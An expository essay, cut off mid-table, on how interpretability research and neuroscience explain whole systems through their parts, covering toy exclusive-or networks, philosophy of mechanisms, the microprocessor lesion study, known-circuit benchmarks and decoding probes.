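# How Visible Parts Produce Collective Function: Methods for Explaining Mechanisms in Neural Networks and Brains

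## Why seeing every part does not explain what the whole does

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that pass numbers through many simple connected units. They can recognise images, translate and write text. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts the connections, often billions of them, until the outputs are good, rather than writing the network's inner workings by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers do not need to understand what the training has produced, and almost never do. Neuroscientists face a similar puzzle in the brain, where a very large number of cells together recognise faces, though no single cell can.

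Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, and much of neuroscience both try to explain what a whole system does by what its parts do. Researchers can read every number in an artificial network, and they have mapped nearly every neuron and chemical connection in a few small animals, but they still have to explain how these parts together produce the behavior of the whole.

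### Two networks that compute the same thing

A network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, can compute exclusive-or, meaning that its output is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Two inner neurons sit between the inputs and the output. Each multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network's output is a weighted sum of the values the two neurons pass on.

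Here are two ways to set the weights. In the counting network, neuron A adds the inputs, neuron B adds the inputs and subtracts 1, and the output is A minus twice B. In the difference network, neuron A takes the left input minus the right, neuron B takes the right minus the left, and the output is A plus B.

| Inputs (left, right) | Counting network: A, B | Difference network: A, B | Output of both |
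|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output in every case but compute it differently. The counting network totals the active inputs and cancels the total when there are two. The difference network checks, in each direction, whether one input exceeds the other. Written as a list, the counting network is 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2 and the difference network is 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Neither "exclusive-or" nor "counting" appears in these sixteen numbers, so a reader has to work both out from the numbers and the wiring, which can be done with a pencil.

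Networks with different numbers can also use the same method. For example, if we double the weights going into neuron A of the counting network and halve its weight in the output, the list of numbers changes but the method stays the same.

Because the two networks use different methods, they can behave differently on inputs the specification doesn't cover. Given 0.5 and 0.5, for example, the counting network outputs 1 while the difference network outputs 0. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should study behaviour as well as internals, partly because edge cases and breakdowns can reveal signs of a particular algorithm. Biologists use the term degeneracy when structurally different mechanisms produce the same function.

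The list of parts is complete, but it explains very little. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) called a system complex when it has many parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily infer what the whole will do. He meant this as a practical limit and did not claim that the whole contains anything beyond its parts and their interactions.

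### The parts, and what researchers can do to them

A neuron in an artificial network is a small formula like the ones above. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part produces for a given input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer computes from the results of earlier ones. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which handles text as a row of positions, roughly one per word or piece of a word. Each position has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions, such as from a name early in a sentence to the position where the model must produce a pronoun. Here, "component" means any part of a network or brain that a researcher can inspect or change separately.

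A biological neuron is a cell that signals mainly by spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along its fibre to junctions called synapses. At a chemical synapse, the cell releases molecules that cross a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and change its voltage, making a spike there more or less likely. Neuroscientists record this activity with electrodes, or with microscopes that detect the glow of calcium-sensitive proteins, because a cell's calcium level rises when it is active. A connectome is a map of the neurons and their synapses, made mostly by electron microscopy of preserved tissue.

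| | Artificial network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Every weight, and every activation on any input | Spikes or calcium signals, usually from a sample of neurons; near-complete wiring for a few small animals |
| Alter | Any weight or activation, to any chosen value | Lesions, drugs, electrical or light stimulation; these often hit many cells and have side effects |
| Repeat | The same input gives the same activations, up to rounding and deliberate randomness; copies are exact | The animal learns, tires and moves between trials; no two brains are identical |

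Sharkey and colleagues describe this level of access and control over artificial networks as impossible in biological systems. It makes artificial networks useful for testing methods of explanation, because when an explanation fails, the cause cannot be missing data, as it could be in neuroscience when some cells went unrecorded.

### What a mechanistic explanation contains

Philosophers of science have spent some decades working out what would count as explaining a whole through its parts. The most quoted definition, from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, such as receptors or neurons, and activities are what they do, such as binding or inhibiting. Organisation covers where the entities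 are and the order, rate and duration of their activities.

Machamer and colleagues' insistence on activities matters for the problem of the weight list. They think it "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only by its entities, their properties, and its inputs and outputs. In a diagram such as A → B → C, the arrows provide the explanation. If nobody can say what specific activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap, however well we know A, B and C. They also define a part's function as the role its activity plays in a larger mechanism. The heart, for example, pumps blood and thereby delivers oxygen, and a sodium channel gates current in the production of a spike. Someone who studied only the channel could therefore describe it completely and still not know its function.

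Later writers loosened the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal version, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. It drops the requirement that mechanisms work regularly, to include those that work only once. It also stresses that every mechanism is a mechanism *of* some phenomenon, and that the phenomenon determines which parts belong to it. An attention head may be essential to how a model completes one kind of sentence but play no role in how it completes another. The question "How does this network work?" is therefore too vague to answer until someone specifies the behaviour.

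There is a dispute about what the arrows stand for. Critics complain that "activity" is undefined, and that the notion does not identify which of a system's many processes are relevant to the phenomenon. The main rival account, developed by the philosopher James Woodward, says that one thing causes another if a suitably clean intervention on the first would change the second. Experimenters can use this idea more easily because it comes with a test. But it has trouble with backup causes. If a second part takes over when the first fails, removing the first changes nothing, even though the first had been producing the effect.

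On either view, predicting something is not enough to explain it. In a standard example used by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, you can calculate an object's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, a statistical model might predict a neuron's spikes very well but share nothing with the process that produces them.

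William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) described two linked strategies for finding mechanisms. Decomposition splits the system's overall task into simpler operations, and localisation assigns those operations to physical parts. Interpretability researchers use much the same method, and Sharkey and colleagues list its steps as decomposing the network, describing what each component does, and validating the descriptions. Localisation is a working assumption that often turns out to be false, since an operation may be spread over many parts.

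### When a system comes apart cleanly

Simon's account of the kind of system on which decomposition works best is still the standard one. He imagined a perfectly insulated building. Good but imperfect insulation separates its rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. Some hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is uniform throughout the building.

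Heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* at a rate *r*ᵢⱼ per degree of temperature difference between them. In a table of these rates with the cubicles grouped by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Over short times each room behaves almost independently of the others, and over long times it depends on them only through their average temperatures. One temperature per room is therefore enough to describe the long-run behavior.

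That last step makes complex things understandable, and it is why a physiologist can discuss the heart without listing its molecules. Simon also argued that we should expect such systems in nature. He imagined two watchmakers building watches of 1,000 parts, one who assembles stable units of ten and another who has to start again at every interruption. With a 1 per cent chance of interruption at each part, the second takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon thought evolution should favour stable sub-assemblies for the same reason. I would not rely on this argument for artificial networks, because training typically adjusts all their weights together.

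<br>

We can't assume that brains and neural networks resemble the building. Simon noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances, so physical distance is a poor guide to which parts belong together. In a transformer, any layer can in principle affect every later one through the residual stream, and we have to measure how many of those possible links matter. Simon warned that complex systems without hierarchic structure "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", and he left open how far the world looks hierarchic only because we fail to see the systems that aren't.

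In *Aggregativity*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (1997) set four conditions for a whole to be nothing more than the sum of its parts with respect to a given property. The property must stay the same when the parts are swapped or rearranged, and when the whole is taken apart and put back together. It must change only in proportion to the parts added or removed, and the parts must neither help nor hinder one another in producing it. The mass of a heap of sand comes close to meeting all four conditions. Very few other properties do, and each way of failing is a clue to how the system is organised.

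An electronic oscillator is an organised whole made by connecting a coil, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source. None of these parts oscillates alone, and the same parts wired differently may not oscillate at all. Circuit theory can still derive the oscillator's frequency from the parts and their arrangement. *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (Wimsatt, 2006) classes the oscillator as a composed system, using a scheme from the biologist Richard Levins. In a composed system, an engineer can learn everything about each part separately and then work out what the whole does. In an evolved system, the subsystems have developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what the relevant parts are. Brains are evolved systems. Trained networks seem to be too, although they run on engineered hardware, because their weights developed together and Sharkey and colleagues report that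 neurons, heads and layers make poor units of explanation.

Williams and colleagues argue that the best way to divide a network depends on whether the aim is to control the system, predict it or detect deception. Interpretability researchers often write as though there were one correct division, but biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one of these as the real level. The argument seems right, though it does not make all divisions equally good. For example, it is false that neuron B in the counting network responds to the left input alone, whatever the researcher's purpose.

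### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three things one might want to know about any device that processes information, using addition in a cash register as his example.

The top level is the problem, which covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds because addition fits what we expect of a bill. The order of the goods doesn't change the total, and buying nothing costs nothing. The middle level is the algorithm and how the device represents numbers. A register might hold decimal digits, add the rightmost column and carry, or do the equivalent in binary. The bottom level is the implementation, which could be gears, transistors or a child with a pencil.

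Knowing one level only loosely constrains the others. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. A person would add the numbers and then subtract the excess. The transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. Likewise, the two exclusive-or networks solve the same problem with different algorithms, while the version with doubled and halved weights differs from the original only in implementation.

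Marr's levels are easy to confuse with the levels of a mechanism, which are parts within parts, such as molecules in cells, cells in the hippocampus, and the hippocampus in an animal finding its way. Marr's levels are different descriptions of the same system. An algorithm describes what the transistors are doing and is not a larger part that contains them.

### Four questions for any method

Observation alone can establish whether information is present in the activations of A and B. In the counting network, these activations distinguish "both inputs on" from every other case, but they are identical whichever single input is on. In the difference network, they show which single input is on but do not distinguish both from neither.

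A network can carry information that it doesn't use. The inner neurons of the difference network encode which input is active, but the output adds their activations with equal weight and so discards that information. Swapping the two activations leaves the output unchanged. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides interpretability methods into those that observe and those that intervene. Finding out whether a network uses the information it carries generally requires a method that intervenes.

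Setting neuron B to zero leaves each network correct on three of the four cases, but B does a different job in each. In the counting network, B cancels the total when both inputs are on, so without it the network outputs 2. In the difference network, B detects when only the right input is on, so without it the network misses that case.

*How are the parts organised?* In the counting network B corrects A, whereas in the difference network A and B handle separate cases. Seeing this requires both the formulas for A and B and the weights that connect them to the output. With only eight numbers, a reader can answer all four questions by hand. The designers of a microprocessor already know the answers for it, which is why two researchers tried the methods of neuroscience on one.

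## Testing the methods on a microprocessor whose workings are known

The idea for that test came from Lazebnik's essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). Lazebnik complained that his own field, the study of how cells kill themselves, produced about 10,000 papers a year, yet its researchers seemed to understand less as the facts accumulated. A schoolteacher had once advised him to try an approach on a problem with a known answer, so he imagined biologists using their usual methods to repair a broken transistor radio of about a hundred parts.

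In Lazebnik's thought experiment, biologists studying radios would sort the parts by shape and colour. They would remove parts from working radios one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, and note which ones stopped playing. One researcher would find that removing a certain wire stops the music, trace the wire to the extendable aerial, and declare the aerial the most important component. Another laboratory would find radios that play without the aerial but need a certain graphite part, and the two would argue until somebody discovered the switch that selects between them. The finished catalogue would help with a burnt-out part, which looks different from a good one. It would be little help if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because neither their appearance nor their wiring shows how they are set. A repairman could fix that radio, and Lazebnik's explanation was that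 engineers have a standard, quantitative language for describing circuits, which biologists lack when they draw arrows between proteins.

*The Tale of the Neuroscientists and the Computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story, in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred hammer-damaged computers and establishes that the video card is necessary for video. Both stories were thought experiments. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording then tested neuroscientific methods on a microprocessor.

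### The chip and its correct explanation

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose as their test case the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring of its 3,510 transistors. Each transistor is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage on one determines whether current flows between the other two. The wiring diagram was accurate enough to build a simulation of the chip that starts old video games normally and shows the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor.

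The games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall stood in for an animal's behaviours. The simulator had no joystick and was too slow for anyone to play them, so each game ran without a player for ten seconds of simulated time.

Any computer science student can say what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. If the instruction is to add, those signals connect two registers, which each store one byte, to the arithmetic logic unit. The sum goes to a register or back to memory. The arithmetic logic unit contains one-bit adders. The simplest adder takes two bits and produces a result and a carry. The result is the exclusive-or from the previous section, and the carry is on only when both inputs are on. Adders are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.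 The explanation has several levels, and most of it doesn't involve individual transistors.

### What the analyses found

Jonas and Kording started with the wiring diagram. They ran an algorithm on a region containing three registers to group transistors by their pattern of connections, as neuroscientists group neurons to find cell types. It found sensible groups: transistors that hold a stored bit, transistors that mostly invert a signal, and transistors that control when registers exchange data with a shared line. However, the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the groups reflect positions in the circuit, and they don't explain what the circuit computes.

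The next method was lesioning. The simulator forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and a lesion counted as harmful if the game failed to draw its first frame. Accounts of the study usually describe this as removing transistors, which is a different kind of damage. Of the lesions, 1,565 stopped none of the three games, 1,560 stopped all three, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped exactly one. These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. The 186 transistors that only one game needed do small generic jobs, such as forming part of an adder, so it would be a mistake to call any of them Donkey Kong transistors. A fourth game would probably have sorted them differently.

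In the recordings, a transistor switching from off to on counted as a "spike". Neuroscientists often plot a cell's firing rate against some property of a stimulus or movement, and call the result a tuning curve. For the transistors, the property was the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors had strong, smooth tuning, similar to what papers on the visual system report for neurons. None of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting brightness. The paper suggests that the tuning may have appeared because brightness and transistor activity both changed from one stage of the game to another.

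They then looked at 64 transistors together. Almost all pairs were very weakly correlated, which suggests that the transistors act independently, yet a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how many would switch at once. Researchers have reported the same combination in real neural tissue and sometimes hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

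Averaging the switching within a region of the chip gives a rough equivalent of the local field potential, the summed electrical signal an electrode picks up from the surrounding tissue. Like brain recordings, the averages had regional rhythms, and their power fell off with frequency in roughly the way that some neuroscientists take as a sign that the brain is near a critical point between order and disorder. But the chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation, and the idea of a critical point hardly applies to it.

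The regional signals also served as input for Granger causality, a test of whether one signal helps to predict another. To test whether region X influences region Y, fit two models of Y at time *t*:

Y(*t*) = *a*₁Y(*t*−1) + … + *a*ₚY(*t*−*p*) + error

Y(*t*) = *c*₁Y(*t*−1) + … + *c*ₚY(*t*−*p*) + *b*₁X(*t*−1) + … + *b*ₚX(*t*−*p*) + error

If the second model's errors are reliably smaller, X is said to Granger-cause Y, and the usual measure of strength is the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances. The test on the microprocessor used the conditional version, which also gives both models the past of the other recorded regions. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that collects arithmetic results) and that the decoder affects the status bits. It also wrongly indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall it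 missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Such a false positive can arise if an unrecorded third part drives both X and Y and reaches X sooner, because X will then predict Y without affecting it.

Finally, they applied non-negative matrix factorisation to all 3,510 transistors at once. This method arranges the recordings as a table of transistors by time steps and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, so that each transistor's activity becomes a weighted sum of a few shared time courses. With six time courses, two matched the two phases of the chip's clock and another matched the signal that indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it. This is the best result in the paper, but it depended on choosing six time courses because that number gave the most interpretable picture. They also recognised the clock by comparing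 the time courses with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and a neuroscientist has no such list for the brain. Even with these matches, the method showed only that the chip has a clock and sometimes writes to memory, which does not explain how it adds.

### Bad methods or a bad experiment?

Jonas and Kording concluded that current methods may not lead to an understanding of the brain, no matter how much data neuroscientists collect. How well these failures support that conclusion depends on which of them a better experiment would have avoided.

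The lesion result depends heavily on the choice of behaviour. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and whether the chip draws a frame is a crude measure of the damage. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* concedes that the lesions could have meant more if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They would at least have identified the adder, though they would not have shown how it adds. Any lesion study using games has a further problem, because the games differ in their instructions, which are stored in memory outside the processor. Even a complete account of the transistors would not explain why Donkey Kong has barrels and Pitfall has crocodiles. It is much less clear that a brain separates program from hardware in this way, since learning changes its connections.

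Poor sampling also hurt the tuning curves and the factorisation. Each game uses only a few colours, and the factorisation covered only the start-up period, when many of the chip's functions go unused. If the experimenters had varied brightness independently of the stage of the game, some of the spurious tuning should have disappeared.

Other failures would remain even with more recording, which improves the estimate of how well X predicts Y but doesn't measure whether X acts on Y. In Jonas and Kording's (2017) online Q&A for *PLOS Science Wednesday*, Kording called this a social problem in the field. He said that statisticians know "functional connectivity" isn't causal, but that every experimentalist he had discussed it with wanted to read it as if it were. Similarly, the wiring diagram was complete and accurate enough to run the chip, but there was no procedure for getting from wiring to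 function.

The paper also used each method once and took the result at face value, whereas a working scientist would use the result to choose the next experiment. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary for Stanford's neuroscience institute, Benster described how that might work. A researcher who drives one transistor's terminals and watches the output soon learns that it is a switch. Doing the same to a handful of transistors reveals the logic gates, then perhaps an adder, and with the wiring diagram the researcher might assemble the whole hierarchy. Neuroscientists can already do something like this, and Benster pointed to work on larval zebrafish in which researchers stimulated small groups of neurons and mapped the response. He was less sure that the approach would scale, because nobody knows what the brain's equivalent of an adder is, or whether it has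 one.

*The Giant Hippocampus* makes the related diagnosis that the 6502 study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. <br>

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) gives that reading, which fits Jonas and Kording's own remark that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. Their study is therefore good evidence that these analyses don't explain a system on their own. It is weaker evidence about what neuroscientists could work out by guessing and testing, since nobody in the study tried that.

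### Brains are not chips

Unlike the 6502, which a small team designed over a few years, brains evolved. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor. Brains also have spare capacity, so other regions can take over from a damaged one, whereas almost half of the chip's transistors are single points of failure. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that the two cases are "not really comparable", and that one group's failure is weak evidence about a field that has spent decades developing specialised tools and theories. But he agreed that more data would not solve the problem.

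Jonas and Kording accept that the chip differs from a brain and warn against generalising too freely, but they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one kind of part, no noise and far fewer modules, and the experimenter can reach all of it. Brains also have rhythms that may act as clocks, and parts that change how they respond to their inputs. Jonas and Kording therefore see little reason to expect the same methods to do better on a brain.

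The reply works well for Granger causality and tuning curves, because a hidden common cause misleads in the same way whatever the system is made of. It works less well for lesions. In the zebrafish study that Benster discusses, destroying small groups of neurons mostly changed how the fish swam without stopping them from swimming, and in one area thought to be important for swimming it made them swim more often. Researchers can learn things from graded effects like these that they can't learn from a game failing to start.

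Jonas and Kording judged by eye that their results fell short of the textbook account. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, proposed a stricter standard for success, which develops Lazebnik's idea that understanding a thing means being able to fix it. Under their definition, you have reverse-engineered a system if you have a short description of it from which you can work out the smallest set of changes that would make it do something else you want. The description must be short because otherwise you could store a copy of the whole system and try every change.

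The two exclusive-or networks show why this is a good test. To make them compute "or" instead, you have to make the output 1 when both inputs are on. In the counting network, you can do this by changing B's weight in the output from −2 to −1. In the difference network, changing the output weights doesn't work, because A and B are both zero whether the inputs are both on or both off. You have to change an earlier part of the network, for example by making A ignore the right input. Someone who knew only the input–output table could not tell which repair to make.

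Gurushankar and Grover also proved that no single procedure can meet this standard for every possible system. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly answer any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. The task is still possible for some systems, including small networks that the same paper works through.

### Networks with a known answer

Jonas and Kording wanted researchers to routinely check their methods on systems whose workings are known, and *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends the same check for research on tinnitus. Researchers have taken the idea further with artificial networks, because they can build a network whose workings they have chosen in advance.

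*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler lists the program's steps and works out which values each step can produce. It then turns every step that acts on one position at a time into a block of ordinary neurons, and every step that moves information between positions into an attention head. In this example, a block of neurons marks each position 1 if it holds an "x" and 0 otherwise, and one attention head averages the marks up to the current position. The compiler reserves a separate place in the residual stream for each variable. Because the head that does the averaging is known, an interpretability method that points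 to a different head is wrong.

Most weights in compiled networks are zero, however, and these networks lack the overlapping, interacting parts of trained ones. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream. The "x" program shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss. A program for sorting numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its inner layers no longer matched the original. The compiled version had stored each number's target position as a choice among separate slots, while the compressed version seemed to store it as a single quantity. Training had preserved the behaviour but changed the mechanism, so the original program was no longer a reliable explanation of how the network worked.

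Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, avoid this problem by training an ordinary transformer to imitate the known program's internal workings as well as its output. During training, they take a part that is supposed to carry some variable, overwrite its activation with the one from a different input, and penalise the network unless its output changes as the program's would if the same variable were replaced. Earlier researchers had done this too, but parts with no assigned role could still affect the output. The new procedure therefore also overwrites those parts and penalises any change in the output. It produced 86 small transformers, each with a known circuit and fairly natural-looking weights.

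Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to score five methods for finding circuits automatically. The score is the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. An earlier comparison, using circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found the two about equal. Knowing the true circuit avoids a problem with that comparison, in which the hand-made circuits were uncertain and a method could score lower for disagreeing with a mistake.

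The known circuits used to check the methods may be incomplete. When Gupta and colleagues replaced parts outside the known circuit with their average activations, the output did not change, but setting the same parts to zero did change it. Zeroing may instead be an unreliable test, and they leave both possibilities open. The networks are also tiny, and each does only one job. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a minimum bar, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their networks will not work on a large language model either.

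Jonas and Kording made that last argument about the chip, but one of the benchmark's own results is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. Edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, did badly. Gradients measure how much the output would respond to a very small change, and in these networks they were tiny, possibly because the researchers had trained the networks until they made no errors. A method can fail a test like this because of how researchers built the test system, and it might not have the same trouble with a network trained in the usual way.

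## Reading information out of activity: tuning curves, decoders and probes

Neuroscientists have long studied single neurons by plotting their tuning curves. To get one for orientation, they might show an animal bars at several angles, repeat each angle many times, and average a cell's firing rate for each angle. If a cell fires 40 times a second for a vertical bar and 5 times for a horizontal one, its firing rate carries some information about a bar's orientation.

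Smooth tuning can arise by accident, as it seems to have done in the microprocessor's transistors. A tuning curve also covers only the variable that the researcher chose to plot and averages over everything else. Suppose a monkey sees object C or object D while doing either a recognition task or a recall task. One cell fires ten times a second for C during recognition and for D during recall, and otherwise stays silent. Averaged over the objects, it fires five times a second in both tasks, so its tuning curve for the task is flat. But a researcher who can tell from other cells which object the monkey saw can tell from this cell which task the monkey is doing.

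### Cells that respond to combinations

A cell has mixed selectivity when its response depends on several variables at once. The selectivity is nonlinear when the response cannot be written as a sum of separate responses to each variable. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term to recordings from the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead. Two monkeys saw two objects in turn, remembered them and their order through a delay, and then either recognised the sequence or looked at the two objects in the right order. There were 24 conditions, from four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks. Many of the 237 recorded neurons responded to combinations of these variables. One responded most when object C came first, and its response to C was stronger in the recognition task.

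The experimenters then removed the ordinary tuning from their data by adding noise to each cell's responses until its average was the same for both tasks, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. A decoder, a classifier trained to read a variable from many cells together, could still recover the task. It did no better than chance early in the trial but improved as the monkey had more to remember. The population also still carried the objects' identity after the experimenters had removed each cell's tuning to it.

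Exclusive-or shows why such cells are useful. Suppose a downstream neuron has one input cell for "left" and one for "right", and fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold *c*. To compute exclusive-or, it must stay silent when both inputs are off, so *c* cannot be negative. It must also fire for either input alone, so each weight must be larger than *c*. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds *c*, and the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs are on. Adding a third input cell that responds only when both are on solves the problem, as neuron B did in the counting network.

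There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to sort the monkeys' 24 conditions into two groups. A weighted sum with a threshold can produce all of them if the 24 activity patterns vary along enough independent dimensions. The estimated number of dimensions for the prefrontal cells reached the maximum of 24 during the second delay, compared with fewer than eight for simulated cells that each carried one variable. The estimate fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task. This correlation suggests that the extra dimensions matter for behaviour but doesn't establish it, and the estimate relied partly on artificial cells made by relabelling the responses of real ones. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* later reported only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas, so it is unclear how much the cortex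 depends on such selectivity.

### Fitting and testing a probe

Interpretability researchers usually call a decoder a probe when it reads the activations of an artificial network. They could use a probe to test whether a layer carries the information that a word is a noun.

1. Run many sentences through the trained network, without changing its weights, and record the layer's activation **h**, a list of *d* numbers, for each word.
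2. Label each word *y* = 1 if it is a noun and *y* = 0 if it isn't.
3. On part of the data, choose the weights **w** and the constant *b* of a linear classifier so that its predictions match the labels.
4. Apply the classifier to sentences that played no part in the fitting, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the commonest label.

The classifier's estimate of the probability that the word is a noun is

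*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*)), where **w**·**h** = *w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*_d*h*_d.

Fitting minimises the average of −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*), which is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The fourth step is essential because a linear classifier with *d* inputs can typically reproduce any labelling of up to *d* + 1 examples. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a probe could fit the results of 4,000 coin tosses perfectly but would predict only about half of the next 4,000 correctly.

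One reason to prefer a linear classifier to a more powerful one is that it finds information in a form the next stage could read directly, since a downstream neuron can compute a weighted sum (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019, *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*). However, it may miss information in a more complicated format.

The conclusion that a successful decoding test supports depends on how the test data differ from the training data. A decoder trained to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog should succeed on new measurements of responses to the same photographs, even in the retina, because the two images differ there too. Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that to claim a region distinguishes cats from dogs, researchers have to test the decoder on cats and dogs it was not trained on.

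They also warn against using the weights to locate the information. For example, a brain scanner might measure two small blocks of tissue, called voxels. Voxel 1 records a signal plus noise, and voxel 2 records only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts voxel 2 from voxel 1, so voxel 2 gets a large weight even though it contains no information about the stimulus.

### Patterns in brain scans

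*Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) reported an early and influential use of decoding in brain imaging. Six people looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures while a scanner measured blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. The experimenters split each person's scans into even and odd runs and calculated the pattern of responses to each category in each half. They counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the pattern for chairs in the even runs correlated better with the pattern for chairs in the odd runs than with the pattern for shoes in the odd runs. They found that 96 per cent of comparisons were correct, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

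Researchers disagreed about whether the part of this region that responds most strongly to faces is an area for faces alone. Haxby and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without any voxel that responded most strongly to either of the categories being compared, and accuracy fell only to 94 per cent. When they used only the voxels that responded most to faces, the pattern identified the category in 83 per cent of comparisons, and did better than chance for every category except shoes. In earlier data, patterns for photographs matched patterns for line drawings of the same category, so brightness or contrast alone does not explain the result. The correlations do not show whether the brain uses the weak responses in a face area to recognise other objects, such as bottles.

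Researchers can also use patterns like these to compare whole systems. Comparing a brain region directly with an artificial network would require knowing which neuron or voxel corresponds to which unit, and researchers usually don't know this. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a method that doesn't need this correspondence. The researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems. Within each system, the researcher then calculates how different the activity patterns are for each pair of stimuli, for example as one minus their correlation. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls the resulting table a representational dissimilarity matrix. It has a row and a column for each stimulus, and zeros on the diagonal.

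With 92 pictures, the matrix contains 4,186 different pairs whether it comes from a person, a monkey or a network, so researchers can correlate one matrix with another. *Representational geometry* points out that this makes the unit-by-unit list unnecessary. A high correlation means that the two systems treat the same things as similar, but they may have reached that arrangement by different computations and may use it differently.

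### Perfectly decodable and completely ignored

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Let *s* be 1 if the input sentence has a plural subject and *t* be 1 if the sentence is in the past tense, with each 0 otherwise. The first neuron's activation is *s* + *t*, the second's is *s* − *t*, and the network's output is half their sum.

| Plural *s* | Past *t* | Activation | Probe: half the difference | Output: half the sum |
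|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |

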